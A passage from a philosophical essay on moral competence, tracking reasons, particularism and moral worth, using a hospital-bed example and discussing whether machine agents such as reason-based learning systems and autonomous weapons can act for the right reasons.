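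When philosophers apply these tests, they vary the ordinary facts and keep morality as it is. Nozick did not want them to imagine "some grand moral change in the universe". For example, the officer's choice should change if Anna's blood pressure recovers, but nobody needs to ask what the officer would do if letting people die were no longer bad.

Nozick found a counterexample to the revised version too. A man does something mandatory after thinking carefully about whether it is right. If it had been wrong, the question would never have occurred to him, and he would have done it anyway for some other reason. His actual decision seems to track rightness, but he fails the first conditional. The handout's repair is to hold his motive fixed and ask what he would do if he considered the act from that same motive. Fischer and Ravizza hold the mechanism fixed for a similar reason, and the repair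 probably faces a similar difficulty, since it needs a way to determine what counts as the same motive.

Nozick also thought that an action could track what is right only if the person knew it was right and wanted to do what was right. The handout rejects this, which is reasonable because the paramedic who reaches for the morphine may track what is right without forming any belief about what is right.

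Nozick noticed that whether an action tracks what is right depends on how we describe it. Suppose an admissions officer gives a bed to Anna rather than to another patient. Her action might track what is right when described as giving the bed to Anna, but not when described as giving it to somebody, because she would fill the bed even on a night when she ought to keep it free. The officer may be competent to choose between patients but not to decide whether to admit either of them.

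### When dependence and reasons come apart

An agent's choices can depend on a fact without the agent responding to it as a reason. Suppose a supervisor secretly watches over the officer who chooses patients by their visit counts. Whenever the counts would lead her to the wrong patient, he edits them before she looks. Her choices now change whenever the patients' needs change, so she passes both of Nozick's tests. But the supervisor is the one responding to need, because she still chooses by visit counts.

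The reverse also seems possible. Suppose the director's secret device is in another officer's brain, this time set to favour Anna. The officer sees that Anna is in danger and gives her the bed without the device intervening. If Ben had been the one in danger, the device would have made the officer give Anna the bed anyway. The officer's choice did not depend on Anna's danger, yet the officer seems to have responded to it.

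Heering's *Actual Control* (2020) allows for this. Most philosophers, he says, think that responding to a reason requires a robust connection between reason and action across a range of possible situations. He thinks instead that the reason must explain the action by making rational sense of it, and that the explanation must not split into independent parts. When the alphabetical officer happens to pick the sicker patient, an infection explains the illness and the alphabet explains the choice, but nothing connects the two.

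If Heering is right, changing one fact at a time provides evidence about an agent's reasons but does not define what it is to have them. The evidence is usually good, because the secret supervisors and brain devices that would make it misleading are rare.

It is harder to say what representing a fact as a reason involves. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a simple version for machines. Their example is a simulated agent delivering a package across a narrow bridge, where it may push people into the water. It has rules to rescue anyone who is drowning and to wait when somebody is on the bridge, and rescue takes priority if it can't do both. The rules remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses among the rest. When it makes a mistake, a "moral judge" supplies the correct action and the reason for it, such as that someone was drowning, and the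 agent updates its rules.

In this design, the agent works out what to do using the fact that someone is drowning as a premise. Baum and colleagues contrast it with systems that are rewarded for good behaviour and choose whatever they expect to bring the most reward. Those systems are more like the officer who fears an audit. But the agent on the bridge doesn't have to find the morally relevant facts, because it receives them already labelled. Baum and colleagues also describe the design without testing it.

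### Success that manifests a competence

Sosa's account of competence explains what is wrong with a lucky success. In his example, an archer shoots well, but a gust of wind blows the arrow off course. A second gust then blows it back, and it hits the target. The shot is accurate, because it hits, and "adroit", because it shows skill. But it is not "apt", because the archer's skill isn't why it hits. Sosa thinks knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because the believer is competent.

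The same thing can happen in a hospital. An officer carefully studies two patients' charts and chooses Anna for a bed. A clerk then mixes up the names on the form, but a porter brings the patient who isn't named on it, so the two mistakes cancel out and Anna gets the bed. Although the officer chose well, this success does not manifest her competence.

Susanne Mantel gives a related account of action in *Determined by Reasons* (2018). On her view, someone acts for a normative reason when the action manifests a competence to do what reasons of that kind favour. To have this competence, the officer must be able to form accurate beliefs about the patients, to be moved to do what the facts favour, and to carry it out. In his review of the book, Clayton Littlejohn uses an example from Donald Davidson to show why a causal link alone is not enough. A climber is so unnerved by the thought that letting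 go of a rope would kill someone that he lets go. The thought causes the action, but he does not act for a reason.

Cunningham, in *Susanne Mantel's Determined by Reasons*, points out that the competences Mantel describes can be triggered by a reliable sign of a fact as well as by the fact itself. If the officer who follows visits infers from them that Anna is in greater need, and acts on that belief, Mantel could perhaps say that the officer acts for the right reason whenever the inference is correct, though 90% may not be reliable enough. If the officer has no beliefs about need, she isn't acting for that reason even in the 900 pairs where she is right.

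Cunningham objects that Mantel's account counts too much as acting for a reason. He imagines Cassidy, who represses her belief that she has made a promise whenever she makes one. Her analyst tells her that these repressed beliefs make her eye twitch. One day her eye twitches, she sees a lunch date in her diary, works out that she must believe she promised to go, and goes. On Mantel's account, she may count as going because she promised. Cunningham doubts this, because people can't reason from a belief they have repressed. The case is not entirely convincing, since someone who works out that she believes she promised will probably also conclude that she did promise, and can reason from that. But it is plausible that, as Cunningham holds, acting for a reason requires being able to use it in reasoning.

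The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discussion of *Determined by Reasons* raises a different problem. Somebody might act for a certain kind of reason just once, with no disposition to do so again. Mantel replies that the disposition may exist but be suppressed by stronger ones. The reviewer answers that it might not exist at all. This is a bigger problem for a theory of acting for reasons than for a theory of competence. A callous officer who is moved by a patient's suffering on one night of her career may well act for a good reason that night, but nobody would call her competent because of it.

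Littlejohn adds that a shopkeeper who cares only about looking virtuous could develop a reliable disposition to do what reasons favour. These accounts of competence do not obviously settle whether his actions would have moral worth, because that depends on his motive.

### Range, luck and help

A disposition to succeed has to hold in some range of situations, and no officer succeeds in all of them. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling explain in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly* how Sosa deals with this in his later book *Judgment and Agency* (2015). He divides a competence into skill, shape and situation. A drunk archer still has his skill but is in bad shape, and a sober archer in a storm is in a bad situation. Either archer may miss and still be competent. The norms of each field determine which conditions matter and how reliable a person must be.

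An archer who hits the bull's-eye half the time might be impressive, but an intensive-care officer who chooses the right patient half the time does no better than a coin toss. The conditions in which someone must be reliable also depend on the task. Intensive-care officers work at night, with incomplete charts and frightened families, so an officer who chooses well only on quiet afternoons lacks the competence her job requires. She need not be able to cope with expertly forged charts. No exact boundary separates the conditions she must handle from those she need not, and anyone who calls her competent should specify the conditions in which she is.

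A helpful environment can hide a lack of competence. Suppose the officer who goes by the number of visits moves to a hospital where the sicker patient always has more visits. She now scores 100%, although she decides as she did before. It seems better to say that the hospital makes up for a competence she lacks than that she is competent there, because she would decide the same way even if that pattern no longer held.

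Accurate charts are also help, and a good officer would make many mistakes without them. But she uses them to find out who is in need, and if a blood test is missing, she orders it. An agent can rely on help and still be competent if she can tell, at least sometimes, that the help has failed.

Luck is less of a threat than it first appears. Sosa says that a success can be apt even if the competence behind it was fragile. He imagines a hunter who has been drinking and shoots in a storm. The hunter is still just sober enough, the wind happens to drop, and he hits the target through skill. Sosa calls the shot apt but not "meta-apt", because the hunter was wrong to risk it. Similarly, if an officer near the end of a 24-hour shift is still just alert enough to read the charts properly, her choice of Anna manifests her competence, even though she might have chosen Ben an hour later.

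Sosa thinks that judging such risks takes a separate competence, and that holding back can also be a skilled performance. An officer who knows she reads charts badly when exhausted and asks a colleague to decide shows good judgement, even if she would have chosen the right patient herself.

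## Recognising what matters in an unfamiliar situation

An officer can weigh only what she has noticed. Noticing was easy in the story of the last bed, because it included little besides the patients' condition, the promise, the suit and the coat. Suppose that on the real ward Anna says she feels better and somebody else should have the bed, just after a clerk has handed her a form about payment. One officer thinks Anna is turning down treatment and respects her wish. Another connects the remark with the form, though nothing on the chart links them, and realises that Anna is afraid of the bill.

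Moral sensitivity is the ability to recognise what matters morally in a situation without being told. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that any sensible way of thinking about a moral situation has to separate the relevant features from the irrelevant ones.

Someone who describes a case in a paragraph has already done most of the work of separating the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones, so the reader has little left to do but weigh them. This is a reason to be cautious about tests of language models that use such cases. According to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*, tests of language models mostly check whether the models match human verdicts.

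### McDowell on why virtue has no rulebook

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) treats virtue as a kind of sensitivity. A kind person reliably sees when a situation calls for kindness, and what she sees is her reason for acting. She need not think of her action as kind, as long as it strikes her as the thing to do. McDowell compares this ability to perception and is willing to call it knowledge.

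Kindness takes more than noticing when somebody is upset. Sometimes an action will hurt one person's feelings, but another person has a right to it, and the right is what matters. A kind person has to be able to see this, so she needs the sensitivity that makes people fair. McDowell thinks the same argument works for every virtue, and concludes that there is a single complex sensitivity to what situations require.

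He also thinks, as some other philosophers do, that some reasons silence others. On his view, a courageous person who stands her ground doesn't see the danger as a reason to run at all in that situation, so she hasn't weighed it and found it lighter than her reasons to stay. If he is right, much of what weighing is supposed to do on the sufficiency claim happens earlier, when the agent sees one fact rather than another as the important one.

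McDowell thinks no one could write down what such a person knows. He agrees with Aristotle that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. However carefully someone drew up a code, she would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong to her, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

Many people find this hard to accept because they think anyone who judges consistently must be following some rule, even if she can't state it. McDowell calls this a prejudice and attacks it with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has been told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004, 1008, and insists he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fitted both the rule "add 2" and the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", and any finite stretch of his work would likewise fit more than one rule.

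McDowell thinks teachers are right to expect 1002, but that their confidence depends on what Wittgenstein called a shared form of life, the common background of human activities and responses that lets people make sense of one another. The philosopher Stanley Cavell, whom McDowell quotes, says this background includes a shared sense of humour and shared ideas of what is outrageous and "what is similar to what else".

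According to McDowell, moral teaching works in the same way. Adults tell a child what to do in a few cases, with some explanation, and she then handles new cases by herself. McDowell thinks the examples refine her sense of which situations are alike, and that she can learn from them because she shares a human nature and a form of life with her teachers. Saying that she had worked out a universal formula would not explain her success, because guessing the right formula from so few examples would be at least as remarkable.

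The number series is an awkward example for McDowell's purpose, since anyone can state its rule. Wittgenstein's argument may show that grasping a rule is never what ultimately makes people go on in the same way, but that would be as true of arithmetic as of ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that Kantians would have no cause for worry if their supreme moral principle had the same status as a basic rule of logic. It also notes that people can "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar may well have rules. McDowell's case that ethics in particular has no complete code rests mostly on how implausible such a code looks.

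### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy explains why moral rules keep running into exceptions by appealing to holism about reasons, which he defends in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. On this view, a fact that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. For example, if something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is no longer any reason to believe it is red, and is instead a reason to believe it is blue.

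Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. The fact that something is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it may count in favour for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. Wiping the sweat from a tired man's forehead is considerate, and that is normally a reason to do it, but it is no reason if he is sweating because he is torturing somebody.

If Ben's brother had forced the officer at knifepoint to make her promise to the family, the promise would give her no reason to let Ben have the bed, not even a weak one. Philosophers call the threat a "defeater" because it stops the promise from counting as a reason. The absence of a threat is an "enabler", which allows the promise to count but is not itself a reason to give Ben the bed.

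An agent can therefore track every item on a list of relevant features and still fail to track reasons. Imagine a program that gives each feature a fixed number of points and adds them up:

- A promise to a patient is worth 3 points.
- A promise made under threat should be worth nothing, so the designer sets a threat at −3.
- If Ben's brother threatens the officer and she promises nothing, Ben loses 3 points, although his brother's behaviour has no bearing on his claim to the bed.

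No other pair of numbers would solve the problem. A threat has to be worth 0 to leave Ben's claim unchanged when there is no promise, but then it cannot cancel a promise. The program may detect promises and threats perfectly, but it has no representation of how one affects the other.

Holism also limits what an examiner can learn by changing one fact at a time. If an officer leans towards Ben when the examiner adds a promise to the case, this shows only that she responds to promises against that background. She might lean towards him just as much if the promise had been extorted, so the examiner has to vary the background too.

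Defenders of moral principles, whom philosophers call generalists, can build the exceptions into the rule. A promise is a reason to act unless it was extorted, unless it was a promise to do something immoral, and so on. Dancy objects that the result is no longer a reason, only a guarantee that there is a reason somewhere inside it. He may be right, but this matters little for competence, because an agent that knew all the exceptions would get the cases right whether or not we called the result a reason. Whether the list of exceptions is finite matters much more, and holism alone does not settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that generalists answer that reasons might vary with context in regular ways that a finite set of principles could capture.

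### Is there a pattern to learn?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the way a moral verdict can change as we learn more facts. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she was right. Later we find out that many more people died as a result, and return to our first opinion.

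Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept that a reason can favour an action in one case and count against it in another, but they reject the idea that no pattern connects the facts of a case with the verdict. People learn words like "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones, and others understand them and often agree. This would be a mystery if right actions had nothing in common that a learner could pick up on. If a teacher chose some pebbles at random and called them "zibs", a pupil could memorise which pebbles were zibs but would have no idea whether the next one was.

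A particularist could reply that right actions do have something in common, but only people who already have moral concepts can see it. Cruel acts, for example, may have only their cruelty in common. On a modest version of this view, the meaning of "cruel" does not include any non-moral description, but cruel acts might still follow a pattern that can be described in non-moral terms. On the bold version, there is no such pattern. This is hard to reconcile with how children learn, because they have to start from what they can see and hear.

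But Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument doesn't show that morality can be written down as rules. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but hardly anyone could describe the pattern they recognise well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. Morality could likewise have a pattern that people can learn but, as McDowell holds, nobody could write down.

Some generalists, including Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, argue that judging reliably in every kind of new situation would require at least an implicit grasp of a full set of exceptionless principles. Critics answer that moral skill can cover a wide range of situations and still fail in utterly novel ones. The critics' view fits competence better, since no officer is reliable in every possible situation.

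### Learning from examples without rules

Engineers use machine learning for this kind of pattern. They supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's answers fit the examples. Nobody writes a moral code, so McDowell's argument against codes does not obviously apply.

A machine's weights are not obviously a code, even an extremely long one. McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why a pupil writes 1002 and not 1004 after 1000. If that mechanism does not turn her judgement into the application of a code, it is unclear why a machine's weights should do so for its judgement.

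Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that an artificial system cannot have practical wisdom, even by learning from examples, because practical wisdom as Aristotle understood it depends on neither rules nor generalisation. They say this is true of practical wisdom by definition, so their argument leaves open whether a system without it might still reliably notice what matters.

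A bigger worry is that any finite set of examples fits many patterns, so a machine may have learned a different one from ours, like the pupil who is taught to add 2 and writes 1004 after 1000. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, cite Delphi, a system that learned from 1.7 million moral judgements by members of the public. Delphi predicted such judgements accurately but had systematic biases, and they conclude that examples alone are not enough for robust moral reasoning. One system's biases are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and Delphi may have learned some of them from the people who supplied the judgements. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a related weakness in agents that learn from human feedback, whose moral behaviour does not carry over to new environments.

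Joris Graff has argued since 2024 that we should expect such failures, and he develops the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026). He thinks AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our form of life. He also thinks they lack the uncodified skill of seeing which features of a situation matter, so we cannot trust them even to behave as if they had moral reasons across a wide range of situations, though they might manage it in limited domains.

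His claim that only participants in the form of life can acquire the skill has become harder to defend. Language models have not lived this life, but they learn from an enormous body of text in which people complain, forgive, joke, rebuke each other and explain why something outraged them, and that covers much of what Cavell had in mind. Lazar is increasingly confident that they can recognise and understand moral reasons in single cases, which would be surprising if the claim were true. However, success in single cases that somebody has already written up doesn't show that a model would notice what matters in every situation, so Graff's warning about trust has held up better than his explanation for it.

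No level of performance could refute his claim that AI systems have no moral reasons of their own. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly argues that a machine can produce the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate and correct you. But trainers and users evaluate and correct language models all the time. Anyone who thinks this doesn't count needs to explain what is missing, such as caring about being corrected.

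*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that began without language and, through trial and error on a shared task, came to use a signal consistently for their own state. The paper argues that they had created their own rule-governed practice. Even if they had, it would not be our practice. For example, a community of agents could all write 1004 after 1000 when adding 2, and correct any member who wrote 1002.

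### The bridge and the drowning person

Baum and colleagues prefer to have the reasons written down, where people can inspect and correct them. Their delivery agent uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed, in which reasons take the form of "defaults", rules that apply unless a higher-ranked one defeats them. The agent's two defaults are to wait while someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning.

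They conflict when someone is drowning and someone else is standing on the bridge, in the way. Suppose the agent has learned both rules but has not yet learned how to rank them. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It finds that both rules apply.
2. It checks whether any next step would obey both. None would, because it can reach the drowning person only by moving forward, and waiting rules that out.
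3. Since neither rule outranks the other, it picks one at random. Say it picks waiting.
4. It removes every action that conflicts with waiting. It may still stand still, step sideways or step back, but it may not move forward.
5. It chooses among the remaining actions and stands still.
6. The moral judge reports that it should have rescued the person in the water, because that person was drowning.
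7. The agent already has this rule, so it only changes the ranking, and puts rescue above waiting.

The next time the agent faces the same conflict, it goes to the rescue. The judge can teach the agent much as adults teach a child, by saying what it should have done and why, without having to state a general theory.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first working version of such an agent. In her initial tests, it learned its reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. She comes close to stating the sufficiency claim. She writes that an agent that consistently takes the drowning person into account in its reasoning shows "reliable competence" and is "akin to a human agent navigating moral uncertainty" under the guidance of sound reasoning. She also values the agent's robustness,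 meaning that morally insignificant changes in the situation make no morally significant difference to what it does.

This consistency also means that some significant changes make no difference. Dargasz points out that people's intuitions about the conflict depend on how likely the agent is to push the other person off the bridge, how much harm that would do, and whether the rescue could still succeed after a delay. Her agent can settle the conflict by a ranking that is the same in every context and therefore ignores all three factors. McDowell says nobody can lay down such a ranking in advance.

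Correcting the agent case by case does not solve the problem. Suppose that on Monday the judge tells Baum's agent that it should have gone to the rescue. On Tuesday there are ten people on the bridge, and the person in the water has caught hold of a rope and can easily wait. The agent rushes forward, and the judge tells it that it should have waited. If it updates its ranking as before, it will now contradict itself by ranking each reason above the other. Baum and colleagues foresee that human feedback may be inconsistent, and they planned to begin with an automated judge that never contradicts itself. But the judge in this example is consistent, because she gave a different verdict on Tuesday in response to a difference that the agent's labels leave out.

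A designer could add a label for the rope and another for the crowd. In a domain as small as the bridge case, the list of exceptions is probably finite, which fits Graff's view that limited domains are manageable. Under a strict ranking of defaults, however, ten people on the bridge count for no more than one. Graff has proposed a model that also builds on Horty's defaults but gives them numerical strengths, so that several weaker reasons can add up.

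In *Moral Principles as Generics*, Ravi Thakral doubts that moral principles are defaults. He compares them with sentences like "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", which is true although most mosquitoes do not carry it. Such a sentence is worth knowing, but it doesn't tell you whether a particular mosquito has the virus. In the same way, "breaking promises is wrong" may help people acquire moral knowledge without settling whether a particular broken promise was wrong. If Thakral is right, a set of ranked principles would be more useful for teaching an agent than for making its decisions.

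All these proposals concern what an agent does with the relevant facts once it has them, and the agent on the bridge is given them already labelled. Jahn and colleagues have extended the design to an imagined therapy assistant that runs on a language model and has to assess, among other things, whether a patient is at risk of harming herself. Patients do not always say so. One might mention only that she has found a new home for her cat, and the assistant would have to recognise why that could matter before it could apply any of its rules.

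## Doing the right thing for the right reasons

An officer who realises that Anna is afraid of the bill might reassure her because she is frightened, or because patients who go home untreated sometimes sue. Anna gets the bed either way, but the officer who is thinking about lawsuits seems to deserve less credit. Philosophers call the credit an agent deserves for a right action its moral worth, which depends on why she did it.

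### The honest shopkeeper

Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He thought that the shopkeeper does the right thing but that his action has no moral worth.

The shopkeeper is unreliable, since he might overcharge a tourist who will never come back, but Arpaly (2002) argues in *Moral Worth* that this is only part of the problem. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the pursuit of profit lead to right actions every time. The shopkeeper never cheats anyone there, but it still seems to be an accident that he acts well. She compares him with someone who reads *Lolita*, a very good novel, for the scandal rather than for anything that makes it good.

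In Arpaly's imaginary world, the shopkeeper could pass both of Nozick's tests, because he would never charge a forbidden price and would always charge a mandatory one. This is a problem for the view that competence is only reliable dependence on the facts. The four-step version of the sufficiency claim handles his case better, because its second step requires an agent to treat the morally relevant facts as reasons, and the shopkeeper doesn't treat the harm to a cheated customer as a reason. Like the officer who follows past visits, he relies on his surroundings to make up for a competence he lacks.

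### Huckleberry Finn

On Arpaly's view, a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she did it for the reasons that make it right. She need not believe that these are moral reasons, or even that the action is right.

Arpaly's main example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes, like everyone around him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, can't find one, and decides to report him. But when he gets the chance, he can't go through with it, and he concludes that he is weak and might as well stay bad.

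Whether Huck deserves praise depends on what stopped him from betraying Jim. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks he was merely soft-hearted. Arpaly agrees that Huck deserves no credit if it was something like the instinct that makes people favour animals with big eyes, because then he wasn't acting for a reason. But she thinks the novel supports another reading. Huck has spent days on a raft with Jim, talking to him and noticing how alike they are. He finds himself apologising to Jim, which nobody else in his society would think of doing. He has come to see Jim as a person without putting it into words, and this is largely why he can't betray him. On this reading, Huck responds to the fact that makes helping Jim right, although he is sure that helping him is wrong.

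Arpaly also describes the opposite case. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He would like to kill Tamara, but he leaves her alone because she is Jewish and he sincerely wants to do the right thing. His action is right, but he deserves no credit for it, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her.

### The Coincident Reasons Thesis

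Julia Markovits defends a similar view. According to her Coincident Reasons Thesis, an action has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that morally justify the action. These reasons coincide if the officer gives Anna the bed because Anna would otherwise die, but not if the officer does it because she fears an audit.

Markovits thinks moral reasons are facts that give the agent evidence about what it would be best to do. An officer who acts on good evidence that later proves misleading can therefore still have done the right thing for the right reasons.

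The thesis is supposed to be neutral about which actions are right. But Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, finds that it has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. This is presumably because few people act in order to maximise happiness. If helping Anna is right because it maximises happiness, an officer who helps her simply because she is in danger is not acting for the reason that makes it right. Markovits treats this as an objection to utilitarianism, though a utilitarian could equally treat it as an objection to the thesis.

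Another difficulty concerns the strength of reasons. Suppose the officer gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's need is a strong enough reason to justify this sacrifice, but not to require it. Some critics argue that a motive has only one kind of strength, so it cannot match a reason that is strong in one way and weak in the other. Markovits could drop the demand that the strengths match, but she would then have to say how much the stranger's need must move the officer.

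It is also unclear how far credit depends on what someone would have done in other circumstances. Suppose an officer stays late to save Anna, but would have gone home if her own dog had been ill. Markovits uses the example of a fanatical dog-lover to argue that an action need not have less worth because the person would have acted differently in other circumstances. That seems right, because the officer did stay, and she stayed for Anna's sake.

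### Did Huck do the right thing by accident?

According to *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney, 2023), the main alternative is the traditional Kantian view that an action has moral worth if and only if the agent does it because it is right. Paulina Sliwa's 2016 version adds that the agent must know what the right thing to do is, and Huck meets neither condition.

Johnson King (2018), in *Trying to Act Rightly*, gives an argument against Huck that comes down to three premises:

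1. An action has no moral worth if the agent did the right thing by accident.
2. If someone has no idea that her action has a certain property, it is an accident that she does something with that property.
3. Huck has no idea that helping Jim is right.

It follows that Huck's helping Jim has no moral worth. Both sides accept the first premise. Arpaly can hardly give up the third, because if Huck half-knew that he was doing right, a Kantian could say that this knowledge moved him.

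Johnson King supports the second premise with examples. In one, a dancer performs a piece that happens to spell out Thomas Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore, a code of arm positions that she doesn't know. She intends every movement, but she performs the poem by accident. In another, a woman promises to watch a friend play at a coffee shop at six on Wednesday and forgets. She goes there at that time anyway, because she wants coffee and the shop gives 80% of its profits to charity. Her motive is good, but she keeps her promise by accident. The dancer is the better example, because Arpaly could agree that the woman keeps her promise by accident, since the promise played no part in her motive.

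Johnson King points out that whether Jim's being a person makes it right to help him depends on background facts, just as the meaning of the dancer's movements depends on a code. If Jim were a serial killer on the run, his being a person would not make it right to help him escape. This responds to the possible objection that only the dancer's case depends on such a background.

This answer may support Arpaly's view more than it undermines it. If someone had secretly changed the semaphore code, the dancer would have made the same movements. Huck might well have acted differently if he had found out that Jim was a murderer. If so, his action depends on at least some of the facts that make it right, whereas the dancer's movements don't depend on the code at all. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, also defends the view that Arpaly and Markovits share. He thinks that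 actions done for the reasons that make them right no longer look accidental once we take conditional reasons into account.

But this defence makes Huck's credit depend on what he would have done if Jim had been a murderer, and the case of the officer with the dog suggested that what an agent would have done in other circumstances doesn't matter. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, argues that this is a problem for everyone. A right action is non-accidental only if the agent would also have acted well in a range of other circumstances. So neither the Kantians nor their rivals can hold both that praiseworthy actions are never accidental and that only what the agent actually did matters. Fearnley accepts that praiseworthy actions are never accidental, and proposes adding a condition about other circumstances to the view that Arpaly and Markovits defend.

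Johnson King thinks Huck Finn deserves praise for caring about Jim and protecting him, but not for acting rightly. Her example of someone who does deserve that praise is Finn, the stormtrooper in *Star Wars* who frees a prisoner and explains that it's the right thing to do. On her view, an action has moral worth when someone tries to act rightly and succeeds, even if they didn't know beforehand that the action was right.

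Cunningham argues in *Moral Worth and Knowing How to Respond to Reasons* that Arpaly and Markovits give credit to people who make serious moral mistakes, and that the Kantian view is too conservative. As his title suggests, he connects moral worth with knowing how to respond to reasons, which is close to competence.

### Is it a fetish to care about rightness?

Many philosophers dislike the motive that Johnson King admires. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith wrote that common sense regards it as "a fetish or moral vice". He was trying to explain why good people's motives change when their moral judgements do. If you convince a good person that she has been supporting the wrong political party, she will usually want to vote for the other one. One explanation is that she wanted all along to do whatever was right. Smith rejects this because he thinks good people care directly about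 honesty, fairness and the welfare of their families and friends, and not just because it is right to care about them.

The charge is similar to Williams's complaint about "one thought too many". His example is a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and saves his wife only after considering whether morality permits it. Critics make the same charge against people who hedge between moral theories when they are unsure which is true.

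Johnson King replies that the contrast between caring about rightness and caring about what makes actions right is much less sharp than it looks. Suppose giving Anna the bed is right because it is fair, and fair because of something else, perhaps that she needs it most. Someone can care about fairness and be badly mistaken about what makes something fair, just as someone can care about rightness and be mistaken about what makes something right. Critics tend to compare a person who cares about rightness but has terrible moral beliefs with a person who cares about fairness and has sound ones, and then blame the difference on the motive. Johnson King thinks the two motives look about equally good when the beliefs are equally good.

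This convincingly answers the claim that caring about rightness is a vice. It is less effective against Smith's point that good people don't care about their children only because it is right. But Johnson King notes that a person can have both motives at once. A father who comforts his son because the boy is crying, and also because he wants to be the sort of parent he ought to be, is not making a fetish of morality.

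In *One Desire Too Many*, Howard responds on Smith's side that the argument from accidents rests on a misunderstanding of how luck relates to moral worth, so it gives us no reason to think that virtue includes a desire to do right as such. He could be right even if that desire is harmless.

The dispute matters for an agent that reliably responds to the morally relevant facts but has no interest in morality. Imagine an officer who thinks morality is a superstition and never asks herself what is right. She gives Anna the bed because Anna would die without it, and she takes promises seriously because people rely on them. Arpaly and Markovits would give her full credit. Johnson King would praise her for caring about her patients but not for doing the right thing, unless she had some inkling that it was right. On Sliwa's view, her actions have no moral worth. Everyone in this debate can accept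 that she is good at her job.

### Can a machine act for the right reasons?

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments against weapons that choose their own targets. They wanted objections that would still apply however good the technology became. John Danaher discusses their work in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, and sets out the first argument as follows:

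1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise comes from McDowell and Dancy, among others. Danaher finds it plausible but says he isn't certain of it. He is more doubtful about the first premise, because machine learning doesn't need written principles and engineers might one day copy a human brain. Progress in machine learning since 2015 has made the first premise even harder to defend.

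The second argument doesn't depend on codes. Suppose a weapon always does what a good soldier would do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think it would still not do it for the right reasons. Their argument can be reconstructed like this:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must either act from a belief and a desire, or take some consideration to count in favour of the action.
2. Machines do not have beliefs or desires.
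3. Machines cannot take a consideration to count in favour of anything, because that also requires a mental attitude.
4. So machines cannot act for reasons, and therefore cannot act for the right reasons.
5. Whoever decides whom to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
6. So there is a serious moral objection to leaving such decisions to machines.

They support the fifth premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who kills only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules but can't appreciate moral reasons. Most people wouldn't want an army made up of either kind of soldier.

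The racist is a poor comparison for a machine that acts for no reasons at all, because the racist has ill will and the machine doesn't. Arpaly defines ill will as responding to sinister reasons, such as a wish to make someone suffer, and distinguishes it from a mere lack of good will. The sociopath is more like the machine, but people may worry about him partly because of what he would do if the rules changed.

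Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that other considerations can outweigh their objection. In Danaher's example, a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine that cannot use moral reasons does so 5% of the time. The machine's lower error rate is a strong argument for using it, but it doesn't show that the machine acts for moral reasons, just as the shopkeeper's fair prices don't show that he does.

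Graff reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in his 2026 thesis. Some researchers have suggested that AI systems would help people make better decisions if the systems' outputs were explained by motivating reasons. For example, a hospital program might recommend Anna for the bed "because she is in septic shock". Philosophers commonly think of a motivating reason either as a mental state, such as a belief combined with a desire, or as the consideration that the agent takes to favour the action. Graff argues that we can't attribute motivating reasons to AI systems on either of these main accounts, so such explanations are misleading. A doctor who reads the program's explanation may well assume that the program would have chosen differently if Anna had not been in shock, which could be false.

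### The functionalist reply

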